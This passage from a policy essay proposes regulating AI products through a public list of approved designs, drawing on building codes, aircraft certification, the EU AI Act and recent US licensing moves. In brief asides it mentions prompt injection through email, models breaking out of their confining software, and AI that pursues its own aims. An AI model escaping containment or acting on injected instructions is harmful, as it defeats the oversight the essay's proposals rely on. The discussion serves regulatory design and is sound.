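| Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules | Doubtful, because there could be thousands of companies to judge |
| Developers can cope with uncertain rules | Not if they are small |

The case for principles is strong for the largest models but much weaker for narrow assistants. Schuett and colleagues themselves say the right level of detail can vary by requirement.

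Anthropic made a similar case against detailed rules in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It proposed that the largest developers publish their safety plans and test results, and warned that rigid government standards would backfire because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is right about tests. The argument is less convincing for a rule about which component may read untrusted text, because such a rule doesn't depend on current tests.

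### Approving AI like aircraft

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a much stricter approach called approval regulation, in which a company may not proceed until a regulator is satisfied that its product is safe. It takes aircraft certification as one model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts, then separately approves the manufacture of copies. For AI, a regulator could require approval before a company trains a model, releases its weights or offers access to it online.

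Aircraft certification resembles a list of standard designs in that one analysis covers every copy, so Boeing doesn't have to prove each 737 separately. But the certificate belongs to the company that applied for it, and a rival can't look up the design and build it without proving it again. Anyone can use a span table, and that openness is the main reason a list would appeal to small developers.

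Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent critic of the leading AI companies. The paper's best argument against relying on a building-code approach is that governments usually act after a catastrophe, as when a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led to the creation of the FAA. Mark and Scher argue that waiting for a failure may be too late if an AI system exceeds human intelligence and pursues aims of its own. People have improved building codes largely by learning from collapses and fires, and a list of AI designs updated the same way is suitable only for products whose failures people can survive and correct.

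Approval regulation faces legal obstacles in the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to give an agency the power to regulate this way. They think the constitutional right to free speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also think courts would probably allow a well-designed approval process even where it affects free speech. They worry most that agencies may make rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

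### Rewards for certified developers

Some American states have considered safe harbours, which reward developers who follow a standard without restricting those who don't. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that the state accuses of a violation can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks. As in Europe, the law rewards companies for following a process.

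A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to give companies relief from differing state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

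Private verifiers could probably update their standards faster than a legislature. But developers would choose and pay them, so a lenient verifier might attract the most customers. New Zealand let private certifiers compete with councils while builders were putting up leaking houses. The government would have to check the verifiers' work and be ready to remove the bad ones.

The reward should also match what the verifier has checked. A certificate about data flow is a good reason to protect a company from a claim about stolen data, but not from a claim that its assistant gave dangerous medical advice.

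### Approval without published criteria

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

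*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers therefore have no published approval criteria to design their models around, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

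Published criteria would fix much of this. Companies could plan around them, and courts could check decisions against them. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish what the tests measure, what result is acceptable and how long a decision should take.

A list of standard designs would help far less, because nobody can yet describe a safe frontier model by its structure. If officials fear that a model is too good at breaking into computers, they need to measure that ability. The list would be useful to the many companies that build products on models the government has already cleared.

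### Ten doublings between editions

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

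If METR's trend held for the three years between editions of the American model codes, the horizon would double ten times:

36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10

2¹⁰ = 1,024

The best public models already have horizons of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 1,024 gives about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. The trend could easily break before then, and a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. But someone writing an entry today has little idea what the models inside it will be able to do by the next edition.

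Some provisions would survive this better than others. The illustrative entry for an email assistant keeps email away from the planning model, and the logic of that rule is the same whether the model can work for an hour or a year. The entry also assumes that a model can't break out of the software that confines it, and that a person will read each draft. More capable models could undermine both assumptions. Each provision therefore needs its own timetable:

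| Provision | What could make it unsafe | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| No email reaches the planning model | An error in the software that keeps them apart | As soon as someone reports one |
| The model can't break out of that software | Models that are better at finding security flaws | Every six months, by letting the newest models attack it |
| A person approves each draft | More drafts, or users who stop reading them | Every year, using records of how people behave |
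| Serious errors stay below a stated rate | A new version of the model | Whenever the developer changes the model |

Constant revision can also hurt small companies, which need an entry to last long enough to recover what they spent building to it. The regulator could make ordinary changes once a year, give companies time to adapt, and reserve faster procedures for dangerous flaws.

### Suspension and expiry

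Building regulators have been slow even in emergencies. The publisher of the western American code took eight months to withdraw the welded steel joint, and England's ban on combustible cladding took effect 18 months after the Grenfell fire. An AI regulator would need to act within hours against a spreading prompt injection.

The law could let the regulator's staff suspend an entry immediately for up to 30 days, but require evidence and a hearing for a permanent change. American agencies can already skip public consultation on a rule if they have good cause, although a court may later find that they didn't. Under the EU's AI Act, an authority can order a company to correct or withdraw a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

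A suspension could restrict a product without stopping it altogether. If someone found a way to steal data through email summaries, the regulator could limit the assistant to messages from the user's own company until developers fixed the flaw. Listing several designs would also help, because developers could switch to another one. Engineers could not do this when the steel joint was withdrawn.

Entries should also expire, so that somebody has to show that a design is still safe to keep it on the list. Otherwise, an old entry stays in force until somebody proves that it is unsafe. A new ICC-ES evaluation report lasts a year, but certificates from outside assessors under the AI Act can last four or five. Four years would be long enough for 13 more doublings. A year seems a better starting point for AI designs, with a shorter period for any that depend on a model's measured behaviour. A slow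 regulator could let good designs lapse, so it would need enough staff to finish its reviews on time.

### Reaching products already in use

A new building code usually doesn't apply to existing houses, and the amended AI Act has a similar exemption. If a company has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules take effect, it can keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to keep an old design even when a redesign would make it safer.

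It is also harder to justify for software than for houses, because developers can often update every copy remotely. An entry on the list could require them to keep that ability. They would also have to register which version of the entry each product uses, so the regulator could find the products affected by a flaw. Copies that customers run on their own computers would still be hard to reach.

The regulator has to learn about a problem before it can order a recall. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will generally give companies 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if somebody dies. California also gives the largest AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. Fifteen days is reasonable for a full account but too long for a first warning about an attack that works on every copy.

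Near misses are also worth collecting. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for American pilots and others to report them, including their own mistakes. AI products could report some near misses automatically. For example, an interpreter like CaMeL's could count the actions it blocks and report any sudden increase. The reports would have to leave out the contents of people's email.

### When many products share one design

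Aviation has a precedent for recalling an approved design. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded nearly 400 of the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA did not let the type fly again until November 2020. Airlines could keep operating because they had other kinds of aircraft. If every hospital in a country used the same listed AI design, a recall could leave all of them without it at once.

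Approving more than one version of critical software would reduce this danger. Suppose 1,000 products need software that tracks where data came from, and any version has a 2% chance each year of revealing a serious flaw. As with the 200 towers, sharing doesn't change the expected number affected, which is 20 a year. But splitting the products evenly between two independent versions changes how the failures are distributed:

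| Outcome in a year | One shared version | Two independent versions |
|---|---|---|
| No product affected | 98% | 96.04% |
| 500 products affected | 0% | 3.92% |
| All 1,000 affected | 2% | 0.04% |

With two versions instead of one, some kind of problem is about twice as likely, but losing everything is 50 times less likely. If only one version is affected, its customers might be able to switch to the other.

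The real benefit would be smaller, because two teams can misread the same specification or make the same mistake, and each version might get only half as much testing. If the entry is wrong, as at Ronan Point, both versions will be unsafe even if they follow it exactly. The regulator could therefore also limit how many customers may use a new design in its first six months, and raise the limit as evidence comes in.

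### A scheme with two routes

The AI Act already contains a small example of a two-route scheme. For certain biometric systems, such as those that recognise people at a distance, a developer who follows harmonised standards in full may assess its own product. If it doesn't, or if no standards exist, an outside assessor must examine the product. For the other listed high-risk uses, including hiring, developers assess their own products whether or not they follow a standard.

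A broader scheme could offer quick certification for listed designs and individual proof for everything else. The times below are only illustrations:

| | Listed design | Individual proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer submits | The product's permissions, components and connections, with results from standard tests | A safety case for this product, with the analysis and trials behind it |
| Who examines it | Any accredited assessor | A specialist panel |
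| Time allowed | Two weeks | Six months |
| What approval means | The law presumes that the product is safe from the hazards the entry covers | The company may sell this version for the stated use |
| When it ends | When the entry expires or the product changes | After a year, or when the product changes |

The email assistant would take the first route, while a new kind of agent that manages a company's finances would take the second. A frontier model would also need individual proof, under the kind of closely supervised principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend. Once approved, the model could become a component in thousands of listed products.

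When a proof succeeds, the regulator should eventually add the design to the list, just as screw anchors went from an alternative material to an ordinary one. But a company that has spent heavily on a proof won't want competitors to use it for free, so it would have good reason to keep its design off the list. To prevent this, the regulator could give the company a year's head start, or charge later users a fee and pass it on to the company.

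### Who would write the list

Since the list would have legal force, a public authority should own it and publish it free of charge. A technical committee could draft the entries. Its members would come from universities, AI companies, assessors and customers, along with security researchers paid to attack each draft. Public officials with no financial interest would then vote on the entries, as they do on American model codes.

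Europe's experience suggests that the procedure has to be open from the beginning. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for a more open process. The consumer organisation ANEC did contribute to the first standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But standards work takes years, and large companies can pay staff to attend every meeting. An EU-backed programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, an average of less than €8,000 each.

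Companies could still try to keep a rival's design off the list, as the steel producers did in *Allied Tube*, or get their own product named as the only approved component. The authority could limit both by describing what a component must do without naming a brand, deciding every proposal by a deadline, giving written reasons, and allowing companies to appeal.

A less visible form of capture is delaying the removal of a weak entry. Opponents of the new Southern Pine values wanted such a delay until more tests were finished. They had a fair technical point, and companies that depend on an AI design might have one too. Staff should therefore be able to suspend an entry without the committee's permission.

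### Avoiding the slower route

If approval takes two weeks for a listed design and six months for anything else, developers will try to make every product look like a listed design. The easiest way is to describe the product narrowly. For example, a company could certify an assistant for drafting email and then advertise it for managing a whole business. The regulator should therefore judge a product mainly by what it can read and do, which an assessor can check, rather than by the company's stated purpose.

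The EU's amended AI Act gives some weight to the company's own description. A component counts as having a safety function if the company intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The Act also covers components whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever the company intended, which makes the rule harder to evade.

A developer could also avoid the slower route by splitting an agent into small products that each match an entry, such as an email reader and a payment tool. To prevent this, the scheme would have to assess connected products as one system. A developer could also add a tool after certification, so the product should run only the tools on a signed list approved by the assessor.

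If proving an unlisted design individually were too slow or expensive, developers would force new ideas into existing entries or not build them, however strict the checks were. The regulator could publish how long applications take and how many succeed. If it missed a deadline, the developer could be entitled to a refund and permission to run a limited trial. The EU is creating supervised test environments, called regulatory sandboxes, which could host such trials. Every member state should have one in operation by August 2027, and small companies will get priority in those that the EU's AI Office sets up.
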